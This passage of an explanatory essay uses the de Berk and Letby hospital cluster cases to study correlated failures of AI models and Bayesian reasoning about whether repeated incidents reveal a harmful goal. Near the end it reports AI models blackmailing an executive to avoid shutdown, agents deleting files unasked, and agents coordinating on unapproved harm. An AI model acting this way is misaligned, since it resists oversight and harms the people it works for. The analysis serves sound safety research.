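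However, the 1 in 49 depends heavily on the assumption that nurses' rates follow an exponential distribution, and Gill and colleagues had no data on how much nurses really differ. Under their assumption, two nurses picked at random have a two-thirds chance of differing in rate by a factor of at least two, and an 18% chance of differing by a factor of at least ten. That seems like a lot of variation, though they describe it as modest. The table shows what happens with less variation, using the gamma family of distributions, which includes the exponential.

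| Standard deviation of nurses' rates | Chance of 14 or more incidents in 201 shifts |
|---|---|
| Zero: all nurses have the same rate | 1 in 180,000 |
| Half the average rate | 1 in 720 |
| Equal to the average rate (exponential) | 1 in 49 |

(The top row isn't 1 in 3.8 million because Elffers fixed the total number of incidents at 27, and here it can vary.)

The average of 3.13 is also open to question because it includes de Berk's own 14 incidents, which would have inflated it if she had been killing patients. Leaving out her shifts lowers the average to 1.7 and the probability from 1 in 49 to about 1 in 640. But if she was merely unlucky, the other nurses were lucky, and their shifts underestimate the normal rate.

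Medical specialists told Gill and colleagues that nurses are interchangeable as far as emergencies are concerned, but nurses disagreed. An incident begins when a nurse decides to call a doctor, and some call sooner than others. Nurses also work different patterns of shifts, and the better qualified ones may get the sicker patients. The wards certainly differed, with incidents in 0.8% of shifts at the Juliana and 4.1% on ward 42. We cannot work out the right standard deviation from these differences, so neither 1 in 49 nor 1 in 342 million can be taken as the true figure. A nurse's rate could also be high because she is a murderer, so although the model shows that her count need not have been astonishing, it does not show that the cause was innocent.

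### Testing a suspect on the cluster that raised the suspicion

All these calculations use the Juliana incidents, which were the reason anyone suspected de Berk, so they are a poor test of that suspicion. Similarly, it would be wrong to accuse a lottery winner of cheating just because they were unlikely to win, since somebody always wins.

Random events bunch together more than most people expect. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, give the example of 1,000 events scattered at random over a year. The chance of eight or more on a particular day is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day has eight or more is above 93%.

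Elffers tried to allow for this by multiplying the Juliana result by 27, the number of nurses on the ward. Meester and colleagues object that this choice was arbitrary, since he could also have counted all the nurses in the hospital or in the Netherlands. A similar cluster anywhere in the country might have led to a prosecution.

Meester and colleagues left out the Juliana figures and tested the suspicion on the Red Cross wards alone. By then, de Berk was known to have worked three shifts on ward 41, not one. The chance of her six incidents on the two wards was about 1 in 260 with the wards pooled, or 1 in 45 after allowing for their different incident rates. Elffers had said he would reject chance as an explanation only if the probability was below 1 in 1,000. Meester and colleagues thought the Red Cross figures were weak evidence that incidents were more common in her shifts, and no evidence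 of what caused the difference.

Watkins had proposed something similar for Sally Clark in his *British Medical Journal* editorial. As Dawid describes the argument, Christopher's death should be disregarded because it had already drawn attention to her. That would replace 1 in 73 million with 1 in 8,500, the figure for a single death, or with about 1 in 1,700 on some estimates of the risk of a second death.

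Dawid thought this was fundamentally flawed, because if courts had to ignore whatever had led to an arrest, they could never convict anyone without further evidence. He also pointed out that Watkins had the facts the wrong way round, since it was Harry's death that had made people suspicious.

Meester and colleagues are right that their test needs fresh data, because a p-value doesn't account for how the suspect was chosen. Dawid is also right about evidence in general, because Bayes's rule doesn't require discarding any data. The cluster counts once, through the likelihood ratio, and a nurse whom nobody would otherwise have suspected starts with the same prior odds of being a murderer as any other nurse. Green and colleagues put those odds at about one in millions. Even if the cluster is a million times more probable if she is a murderer, coincidence may still be the better explanation.

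The econometrician Aart de Vos tried this for de Berk. He took prior odds of 1 in 100,000 and multiplied them by 7,000 for the 14 incidents, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 5 for a diary entry about a "compulsion" and 1/2 because she had never confessed. This gave odds of 8.75 to 1 on guilt, a probability of about 90%, which he considered too low for a conviction. Meester and colleagues thought his numbers could hardly be justified, and de Vos also treated the four items as independent. But his calculation includes a prior, unlike the figure of 1 in 342 million.

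### Calling an event suspicious because the suspect was there

The appeal judges in 2004 said no statistical calculation had played any part in their verdict, which rested on medical evidence. According to Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, the statistics had affected the medical evidence. Several experts had stated that they classified incidents as inexplicable because de Berk was present at so many. The court thought toxicology had proved one poisoning, and it then inferred the others partly because her presence at so many incidents seemed improbable.

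Her presence counted against her twice. It helped get ordinary emergencies classified as suspicious, and then her presence at so many suspicious emergencies seemed remarkable. Investigators attributed one incident to her, then reclassified it as not an incident when they later found that she had been on holiday.

Incidents can also be relabelled in the suspect's favour. The philosopher Ton Derksen, who campaigned for de Berk, revised the data by removing incidents that the court hadn't held her responsible for. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong used his figures in an early draft of their paper and got a chance of 1 in 9 instead of 1 in 49. When they noticed what he had done, they went back to Elffers's data, because removing incidents on the basis of the verdict makes no statistical sense.

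### Searching only the suspect's shifts

Investigators counted eight incidents at the Juliana, all in de Berk's 142 shifts and none in the other 887. They had no formal definition of an incident, relied partly on the memories of staff who knew what the investigators were looking for, and discarded incidents outside her shifts. More of these came to light later.

Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong calculated how much a few forgotten incidents would matter:

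| Incidents missed in the other 887 shifts | Chance of at least eight in de Berk's shifts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 260,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,900 |

If eight incidents had been missed, the records would be wrong for fewer than 1% of the other shifts, but correcting them would make the probability almost 5,000 times as large. The smallest probabilities are the most sensitive to such errors because they depend on a count of zero that nobody had checked properly.

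Elffers also took the total number of incidents as given, so he could test how they were shared among the nurses but not the more basic question of whether there had been unusually many. If a ward has no more emergencies than usual, it is harder to believe that someone is causing them. The Juliana ward had recorded no incidents in the year before the period Elffers studied, which made the eight in that period look like a sharp increase. But in the year before that, it had recorded more than eight. The hospital director hadn't passed on those figures because the ward had a different name then.

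### The Royal Statistical Society's advice

Cases like this led the society to commission *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, which the statistician Peter Green and four others wrote for police, lawyers, courts and expert witnesses.

Their main remedy for biased labelling is blinding. A lead investigator knows everything about the case, but the toxicologists and pathologists don't learn which patients the suspect could have reached until they have recorded their conclusions. Warning experts about bias, or telling them to ignore what they know, doesn't work well enough, because much of the effect is unconscious. American forensic pathologists have strongly resisted blinding. They argue that the circumstances of a death may always be relevant to its cause, which seems reasonable for a death certificate. But in a trial, the court will consider the suspect's presence for itself, so it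 will count that evidence twice if the pathologist has already taken it into account.

Green and colleagues also want investigators to list all the rival explanations. If they consider only murder and coincidence, any evidence against coincidence becomes evidence of murder. Deaths may also rise because a ward has started to take sicker patients, lost experienced staff or changed its procedures. In Toronto, investigators suspected a nurse after a cluster of deaths on a neonatal ward, and people realised only later that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles might have been responsible. On an English ward, deaths began to rise when the supplier of milk formula changed.

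Sometimes record-keeping alone makes deaths seem to cluster on one nurse's shifts. Gill (2026), in *There to care; not to kill*, describes the case of Daniela Poggiali, an Italian nurse convicted of murder and later cleared. Many of the recorded times of death on her ward were actually the times when someone checked the patients during a shift handover. Poggiali usually clocked in shortly before one handover and out shortly after the next, so she was on duty for both.

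Some such explanations would be embarrassing, so hospital managers may not be the best people to suggest them. Green and colleagues therefore recommend a panel that is independent of both the suspect and the employer. A court can't expect the accused to suggest explanations either. When the judges asked de Berk why so many of her patients had died, she had no idea.

An appendix uses an invented example to show how small errors compound. A ward has 16 suspicious deaths in 45 shifts, and investigators want to know whether one nurse is responsible. Deaths are more common in the morning, and she works most of the morning shifts. The example also includes a slight bias in the experts' judgement: because they know whom the police suspect, they call two more deaths suspicious when she was on duty and two fewer when she was not.

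| | Shifts | Suspicious deaths, fair labels | Suspicious deaths, biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse on duty, morning | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Nurse on duty, other times | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Nurse off duty, morning | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Nurse off duty, other times | 28 | 4 | 3 |
| p-value, ignoring time of day | | 0.017 | 0.0007 |
| p-value, allowing for time of day | | 0.378 | 0.031 |

When the deaths are labelled fairly and the analysis properly allows for the time of day, there is nothing unusual to explain. Labelling the deaths unfairly or not allowing properly for the time of day is enough on its own to bring the p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Together, the two mistakes reduce the calculated chance of such a result for an innocent nurse to about 1 in 1,400, even though the experts changed their minds about only four deaths.

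Green and colleagues think clusters have some value as evidence. The English doctor Harold Shipman may have killed up to 250 patients, and better monitoring of death rates could have exposed him years earlier. But early worries about his death rate weren't enough to prosecute him. The police charged him after they found altered wills, falsified medical records and lethal doses of sedatives.

### Lucy Letby

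The report came out in September 2022, shortly before the trial of Lucy Letby, a nurse on the neonatal unit at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. Juries convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. She is serving 15 whole-life terms, and the courts refused her leave to appeal after each of her two trials.

The prosecution showed the jury a chart of 25 suspicious events against the shifts of 38 nurses, but offered no formal statistical analysis. Letby was present at all 25. Gill, who is campaigning for a retrial, argues that the chart has the same faults as the de Berk data. Nobody has fully explained how the events were chosen, and one had to be dropped because Letby turned out not to have been there. He also says that only about five of the 38 nurses worked comparable hours with the sickest babies. He cites a 2025 analysis by the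 statistician John O'Quigley. O'Quigley, quoted by the legal magazine The Justice Gap, said the chart shows only that "when the suspected nurse was on duty – she was on duty". His analysis allowed for suspicious events missing from the chart and found that the unluckiest nurse would probably have been present at about as many as Letby.

These criticisms of one part of the evidence can't establish that nobody harmed the babies, which is mainly a medical question. The prosecution also relied on medical evidence, including blood tests that it said showed insulin poisoning, though other experts dispute that evidence too. The Royal Statistical Society has been more cautious than Gill. *The RSS writes to the chair of the Lucy Letby inquiry* describes a 2023 letter in which the society stressed how hard it is to draw conclusions from clusters of deaths in hospitals, without claiming that Letby was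 innocent.

Officially, Lucy Letby's convictions stand. A public inquiry that took them as its starting point reported in September 2026 and found a "complete failure" to protect the babies, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which sent Sally Clark's case back to the Court of Appeal, is reviewing Letby's. In July it directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation, and the police opened a formal inquiry in August. According to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*, this is understood to concern an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reported that her lawyers asked for an urgent review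 in November, citing concerns about a prosecution expert and alleged failures of disclosure. By early December the commission had not announced whether it would refer the case to the Court of Appeal.

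## How strongly are the failures of AI models correlated?

Elffers, the court's expert in the de Berk case, assumed that incidents on her wards happened independently. That assumption is even harder to defend for AI models. A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Rival companies' models have different weights but learned from much of the same text. Engineers had already found in the 1980s that failures in ordinary software were not always independent.

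### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers often protect a machine against a broken part by installing three copies of the part, so that the two good ones can outvote the bad one. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams write a program for the same job without consulting each other, and the computer uses the majority answer. If each program fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two programs will both fail on 1 input in a million.

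In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor, and was accepted only if it passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

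Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times, based on the paper's test statistic. This happened 1,255 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and the same program from California also failed on all 323 of those tests. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

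Several students made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which other researchers had debugged in an earlier experiment. They also warned that they had tested only one fairly small program.

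### Some inputs are harder than others

Two NASA researchers had already worked out why this could happen. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, define θ(x) as the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail on the input x. If you pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, that gives

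P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The same identity explains the extra double deaths among families with hidden differences in risk, with inputs here taking the place of families. Programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs each cause 10% of programs to fail, and the other 99% cause no failures. On average, a program fails on 1 input in 1,000, and two programs fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as independence predicts.

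An input can have a high θ because it is difficult in itself or because most programmers learned the same wrong method at college. The model doesn't distinguish between these two causes, and the same ambiguity affects nearly all the research on AI errors.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. More than half of the pairs of imperfect programs written by different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three languages, was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains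 them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and two sound programs can easily outvote it.

### What AI models share

How strongly we should expect two AI failures to be correlated depends on what lies behind both of them.

| What is compared | What both have in common | What can differ |
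|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model to one prompt | Weights, training data, instructions and the question itself | Random choices the model makes while writing |
| One model's work on different tasks | Weights, training data and usually the developer's standing instructions | The task |
| Models from one family | The developer's methods, much of the training data, sometimes inherited weights | Size, version and later training |
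| Models from different developers | Much public text and similar training methods | Weights, private data and instructions |

Researchers usually compare models on the same test questions. The models in the last two rows then also share those questions, including any faults in them.

### How many observations is a repeated failure worth?

Survey statisticians have a formula for the effective number, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a larger set of correlated ones. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n. If every pair of measurements has correlation ρ, the variance of the average rises to

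(σ²/n) × (1 + (n - 1)ρ)

An average of m independent measurements would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. Adding observations averages out the errors specific to each one, but not the error they all share.

| Correlation | 10 observations | 100 observations | 1,000 observations | Ceiling |
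|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand incidents carry about as much information as ten independent ones. This is a rough estimate, because the formula treats every pair of incidents as equally correlated, which real incidents won't be.

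### Asking one model again

People often ask a model the same question several times and take the majority answer. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much this helps by having seven models judge, ten times per item, whether answers to reasoning problems matched a reference answer. In the larger and easier part of their material, where right and wrong answers were evenly balanced, the correlation between two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Ten ratings were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

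In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small and medium-sized models for rough estimates of quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly, and collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. Across all the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906. Once they had allowed for a model's average error on each question, its repeated answers were almost independent, with correlations between -0.010 and +0.032.

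Both results are right. Suppose a model's estimates for one question are on average a hundred times too high, with some 80 times too high and others 120. If you don't know about the hundredfold error, you can learn a great deal from a single answer, because the next will almost certainly be far too high as well. Once you know the average error, learning that one answer was 80 times too high doesn't help you predict the next.

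Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. Letting the copies see and revise each other's answers reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged.

The effective number of independent observations depends on what you want to know. A thousand runs of one model on one prompt give close to a thousand observations of how often it fails on that prompt, but hardly more than one observation of how often it fails on prompts in general.

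### One model on different tasks

Repeated incidents from a deployed model usually happen on different tasks, and few researchers seem to have directly measured how correlated failures are across tasks. These failures are correlated for an observer who doesn't know the model's flaws, as with families whose risks are hidden.

In an invented example, 1 model in 100 has a flaw that makes it fail on 1 task in 10, and the rest fail on 1 task in 10,000. A model picked at random has about a 1 in 900 chance of failing on a given task. If it does fail, it probably has the flaw, and its chance of failing on the next task rises to about 1 in 11. The correlation between the two failures is 0.09, even though the failures of a model with the flaw are independent of each other. Testing one randomly picked model on 1,000 tasks gives about as much information about the failure rate across all the models as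 testing 11 models on one task each.

Fortuna and Bertalanič provide some indirect evidence about real models. All 15 models they tested overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, switching at around a million. This bias was consistent across questions, but it explained only about 17% of the variation in a typical model's average errors. Most of the error was specific to the question. That suggests one model's failures are less correlated across different tasks than across repeated attempts at the same task, though estimating quantities is very different from the work most deployed models do.

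### Models from the same family and from rival developers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used public leaderboard results for 349 models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another 71 from Stanford University's Helm. On Helm, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random choice. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

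On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and so did sharing a basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

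These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both have made one. They don't measure how often both go wrong on the same question, so they are not correlations in the sense of ρ. Several 2026 studies come closer to measuring ρ.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 models from five families assess true and false claims, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine well-known models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were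 already known.

| Source | Errors compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Probe readings, models from the same family | 0.36 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Probe readings, models from different families | 0.26 |
| Kohli | Judgements about pairs of sentences | 0.39 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Single estimates by different models | 0.59 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different models' average errors on each question | 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme questions |
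| Spiro | Forecasts | 0.77 |

The forecasting figure of 0.77 is weak evidence that the models share flaws, although Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for human forecasters. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), and every forecaster faces the same outcomes, which can make errors correlate even when forecasts are unrelated. For example, if half the events happen and two people forecast them by independently picking random numbers between 0 and 1, their errors correlate at 0.75. The fact that all three models overestimated the chance of "Yes", by averages of between 7 and 14 percentage points, is stronger evidence of shared flaws.

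Kohli's result doesn't have this problem. Under the formula above, nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. Exactly two votes, as in the paper's title, would require a correlation of about 0.44. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would hardly ever agree on a wrong answer.

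Choosing models from different families helped less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues use the same formula as for two deaths in one family, extended to unequal error rates:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 - p₁)p₂(1 - p₂))

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, but the true figure could be as high as 5%. In the experiment, the fall in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduced joint mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and joint mistakes went up slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's error rate mattered about as much as the correlation, so an error-prone model from another family may be a worse check than a more accurate one from the same family. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect any extra correlation within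 families.

Mixing models made more difference when the task was writing programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. A vote among five programs from a mix of models raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt, for instance to request an unconventional solution, hardly affected which tests a program failed.

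### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the two leaderboards with a method that psychologists use for exams. The method gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses them to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. Any correlation left over is more than ability and difficulty can explain. Once they had allowed for difficulty, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues.

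But the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors appeared almost uncorrelated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, some of those questions turned out not to be hard for every model, and the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently detailed description of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared errors, so a list of right and wrong answers can't show on its own whether the questions were hard or the models had the same weakness.

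Kohli measured difficulty separately, by how much the 100 people disagreed about each item. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, but the actual panel was right only 72% of the time. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer measure. However, the items people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for a language model. The kinds of mistake the judges made are perhaps better evidence of a shared weakness. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were to answer "contradiction" where most people saw none, though that was the right answer to only 16.5% of the items.

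Errors in the answer key can also produce correlation, especially between good models. Suppose two models each answer 95% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, but 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. Both models will lose marks for giving the right answer on nearly all of the questions where the key is wrong. They will be marked wrong together on about 5% of the exam, instead of the 1% expected if their marks were independent. The correlation is between 0.4 and 0.5, even though the models share no flaw. This could be one reason why Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong.

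Wrong answer keys matter more in some studies than in others. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of the exam questions that Helm uses, found that questions with suspect keys looked much harder than the rest, as they would if the models were often right and the key wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their reference answers as possibly wrong, but leaving those out changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%.

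Some pairs of models share more mistakes than others on the same test, which hard questions and wrong answer keys don't readily explain. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how similarly the models wrote. Pairs that wrote more alike also gave the same wrong answers more often on ten unrelated tests, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was modest, averaging about 0.2, but it appeared on all ten tests. This suggests that at least part of the correlation between models' failures comes from the models themselves.

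If someone relies on two models to check each other, the cause of the correlation makes little difference as long as the tasks stay the same. Knight and Leveson said much the same about programs. The cause matters more when the tasks change, because a shared weakness will also affect the new tasks, whereas a faulty answer key will not.

### From wrong answers to harmful actions

These studies measured wrong answers, bad estimates or faulty programs. None measured how often different models, or one model on different tasks, take harmful actions such as deleting someone's files without permission. Harmful actions could be more strongly correlated than these errors if models have learned the same harmful behavior from similar training, or less strongly correlated if the harm depends on the tools and instructions in a particular job.

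Tieman and Markou mention one real case, a 2026 hack of Hugging Face in which hundreds of AI agents worked together on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. The case shows that many agents can go wrong together. But because coordinating agents influence one another, we can infer little from their number about how often agents acting separately would have done the same thing.

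Harmful actions are also much rarer than wrong answers, so, as with cot deaths, even a small correlation greatly raises the chance of two occurring together. If two models each did something harmful on 1 task in 10,000, and these failures were independent, both would do so on the same task about once in 100 million tasks. With a correlation of 0.26, the lowest in the table, it would happen about once in 38,000. Nobody knows whether correlations measured on common mistakes apply to events that rare.

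## What do repeated incidents from one AI model show about its goals?

Suppose an AI agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete, three times in one week. One flaw in the model, or in the instructions its developers gave it, could have caused all three deletions without any aim behind them. After the third time, though, few people would blame bad luck, and some would suspect that the agent has an aim of its own.

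So an investigator has at least three explanations to compare. The incidents may be independent, rare mistakes by a basically sound model. They may come from a shared fault, a defect in the model or its instructions that causes repeated incidents without serving any goal of the model. Or they may be goal-directed misbehaviour, harmful conduct that serves a goal the model has but its developers did not intend. These correspond roughly to bad luck, a dangerous gene and a murderous parent in the Clark case. This comparison is inferred from the arithmetic and does not appear in the AI companies' reports on their own incidents.

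### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. Before anything goes wrong, an investigator thinks there is a 98% chance that a model is sound, a 1.9% chance that it has a shared fault and a 0.1% chance that it has a harmful goal. A sound model causes an incident at 1 in 1,000 opportunities. A model with either the fault or the goal causes one at 1 in 10. The model then causes three incidents at its first three opportunities.

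If the model is sound, the chance of this is 0.001³, or 1 in a billion. If it has the fault or the goal, the chance is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Bayes's rule multiplies each of these by the prior probability of the explanation:

- Independent chance: 0.98 × 0.000000001 = 0.00000000098
- Shared fault: 0.019 × 0.001 = 0.000019
- Goal: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the last column of the table. The earlier columns come from the same calculation with fewer incidents.

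| Explanation | Before any incident | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chance | 98% | 33% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Shared fault | 1.9% | 64% | 94.5% | 95% |
| Goal | 0.1% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Three incidents practically rule out chance and make a harmful goal fifty times as probable as before, so the investigator is right to take that possibility more seriously. But a shared fault is 19 times as probable as a harmful goal, the same ratio as before the incidents.

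The probability of a goal would still be about 5% if the model had caused three incidents in 30 opportunities, a less extreme record than three in three.

An investigator who overlooks the possibility of a shared fault, and compares only chance with a harmful goal, would get odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the goal from the same evidence, a probability above 99.9%. This investigator has used Bayes's rule and avoided the prosecutor's fallacy, but has wrongly assumed that every model without a harmful goal is free of faults. Under that assumption, the chance of three innocent incidents is 1 in a billion. It rises to about 1 in 53,000 when models with a fault but no harmful goal are included. Leaving out the shared fault is the same error as squaring 1 in 8,543, because both treat the incidents as independent.

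### When further incidents help

In the example, a fourth or even a fortieth incident would leave the odds of a fault versus a goal at 19 to 1. Similarly, more deaths in a family could not show whether it had the gene or a killer.

Further incidents help distinguish a goal from a fault if the two would produce incidents at different rates. Suppose a goal leads to an incident at 1 in 5 opportunities and a fault at 1 in 10. Each incident then doubles the odds of a goal relative to a fault. If the probability of a goal starts at 5%, it rises to about 30% after three incidents in a row, 63% after five and 98% after ten.

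Opportunities that pass without an incident are also evidence, and they favour the explanation that predicts the lower rate of incidents. If there are 20 incidents in 100 opportunities, the odds that the model has the goal rise about 85-fold, but if there are only 10, the odds fall about 40-fold. The calculation therefore requires the number of opportunities as well as the number of incidents.

A harmful goal could also cause fewer incidents than a fault. A model that acted on its goal only when the stakes were high or nobody was checking might misbehave at 1 in 20 opportunities. If a faulty model misbehaved twice as often, each incident would halve the odds that the model has a harmful goal rather than a fault, and a long run of blatant failures would be evidence of a fault.

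All this assumes that the investigator knows how often a goal or a fault would cause an incident. Suppose instead that a goal would cause one at 1 in 5 opportunities, while half of all faults would do so at 1 in 50 and the other half at 1 in 5. A long run of incidents makes the milder faults very unlikely, but the more serious ones would cause incidents as often as the goal would. The run can therefore at most double the odds of a goal, from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, or a probability of about 9.5%. When the rates were known to be 1 in 5 for a goal and 1 in 10 for a fault, ten incidents were enough to raise that probability to 98%.

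In practice, the uncertainty is probably at least this large, because both faults and goals can be trivial or severe and may affect behavior on only some tasks. Sesardic's calculation for the Clark case was similarly uncertain because nobody had measured the risk of a second murder.

### Where the parallel with Sally Clark breaks down

Clark's defenders showed that two cot deaths in a family may be correlated, which made the innocent explanation more probable than the jury had heard. The same argument helps an AI developer much less, because a goal stored in a model's weights is also a shared cause, present in every copy of the model and on every task. We would expect a model's incidents to be correlated whether they came from a harmful goal or a fault, so showing that they are not independent doesn't rule out a harmful goal.

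The prior is also harder to estimate. Dawid and Sesardic disagreed about how to count murdered babies, but they could at least start from official statistics. There is no such count of models with harmful goals, and people who study AI disagree about how probable such goals are. In the example, the disagreement passes straight through to the answer:

| Prior probability of a goal | Probability after three incidents |
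|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 1.9%, the same as a fault | 50% |

The 5% illustrates the calculation and is not a finding about real models, just as Dawid's 3.5% was not a finding about Sally Clark. Two investigators can agree about every incident and still reach very different conclusions about the model's goals.

Someone running an AI model mainly needs to know what it will do next, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether the accused is guilty. After three incidents, the model in the example has about a 1 in 10 chance of causing another at the next opportunity, whether it has a fault or a goal, and a shared fault can delete just as many files. That risk is enough reason to stop using the model before settling the question of intent. Intent matters more for the repair. If an agent misreads a common folder name, its developers can correct that and check the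 correction, but an agent that deletes files to achieve a goal may find another way to achieve it.

### Sixteen models in a few scenarios

The best-known evidence that AI models might have harmful goals comes from experiments by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), its researchers put 16 leading models from several developers into fictional companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. The researchers gave the models only harmless business goals, then tested what they would do when the company planned to replace them or when its plans conflicted with the goal it had assigned.

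In one scenario, Claude found evidence of an executive's affair in company emails and threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped a plan to shut the model down. The highest blackmail rate for any model was 96%, according to *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025). Models from every major provider in the experiments did something similar at least some of the time.

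A rate of 96% rules out chance, but it is much stronger evidence about one scenario than about models' behaviour in general, because every run uses the same plot and wording and offers few acceptable ways out.

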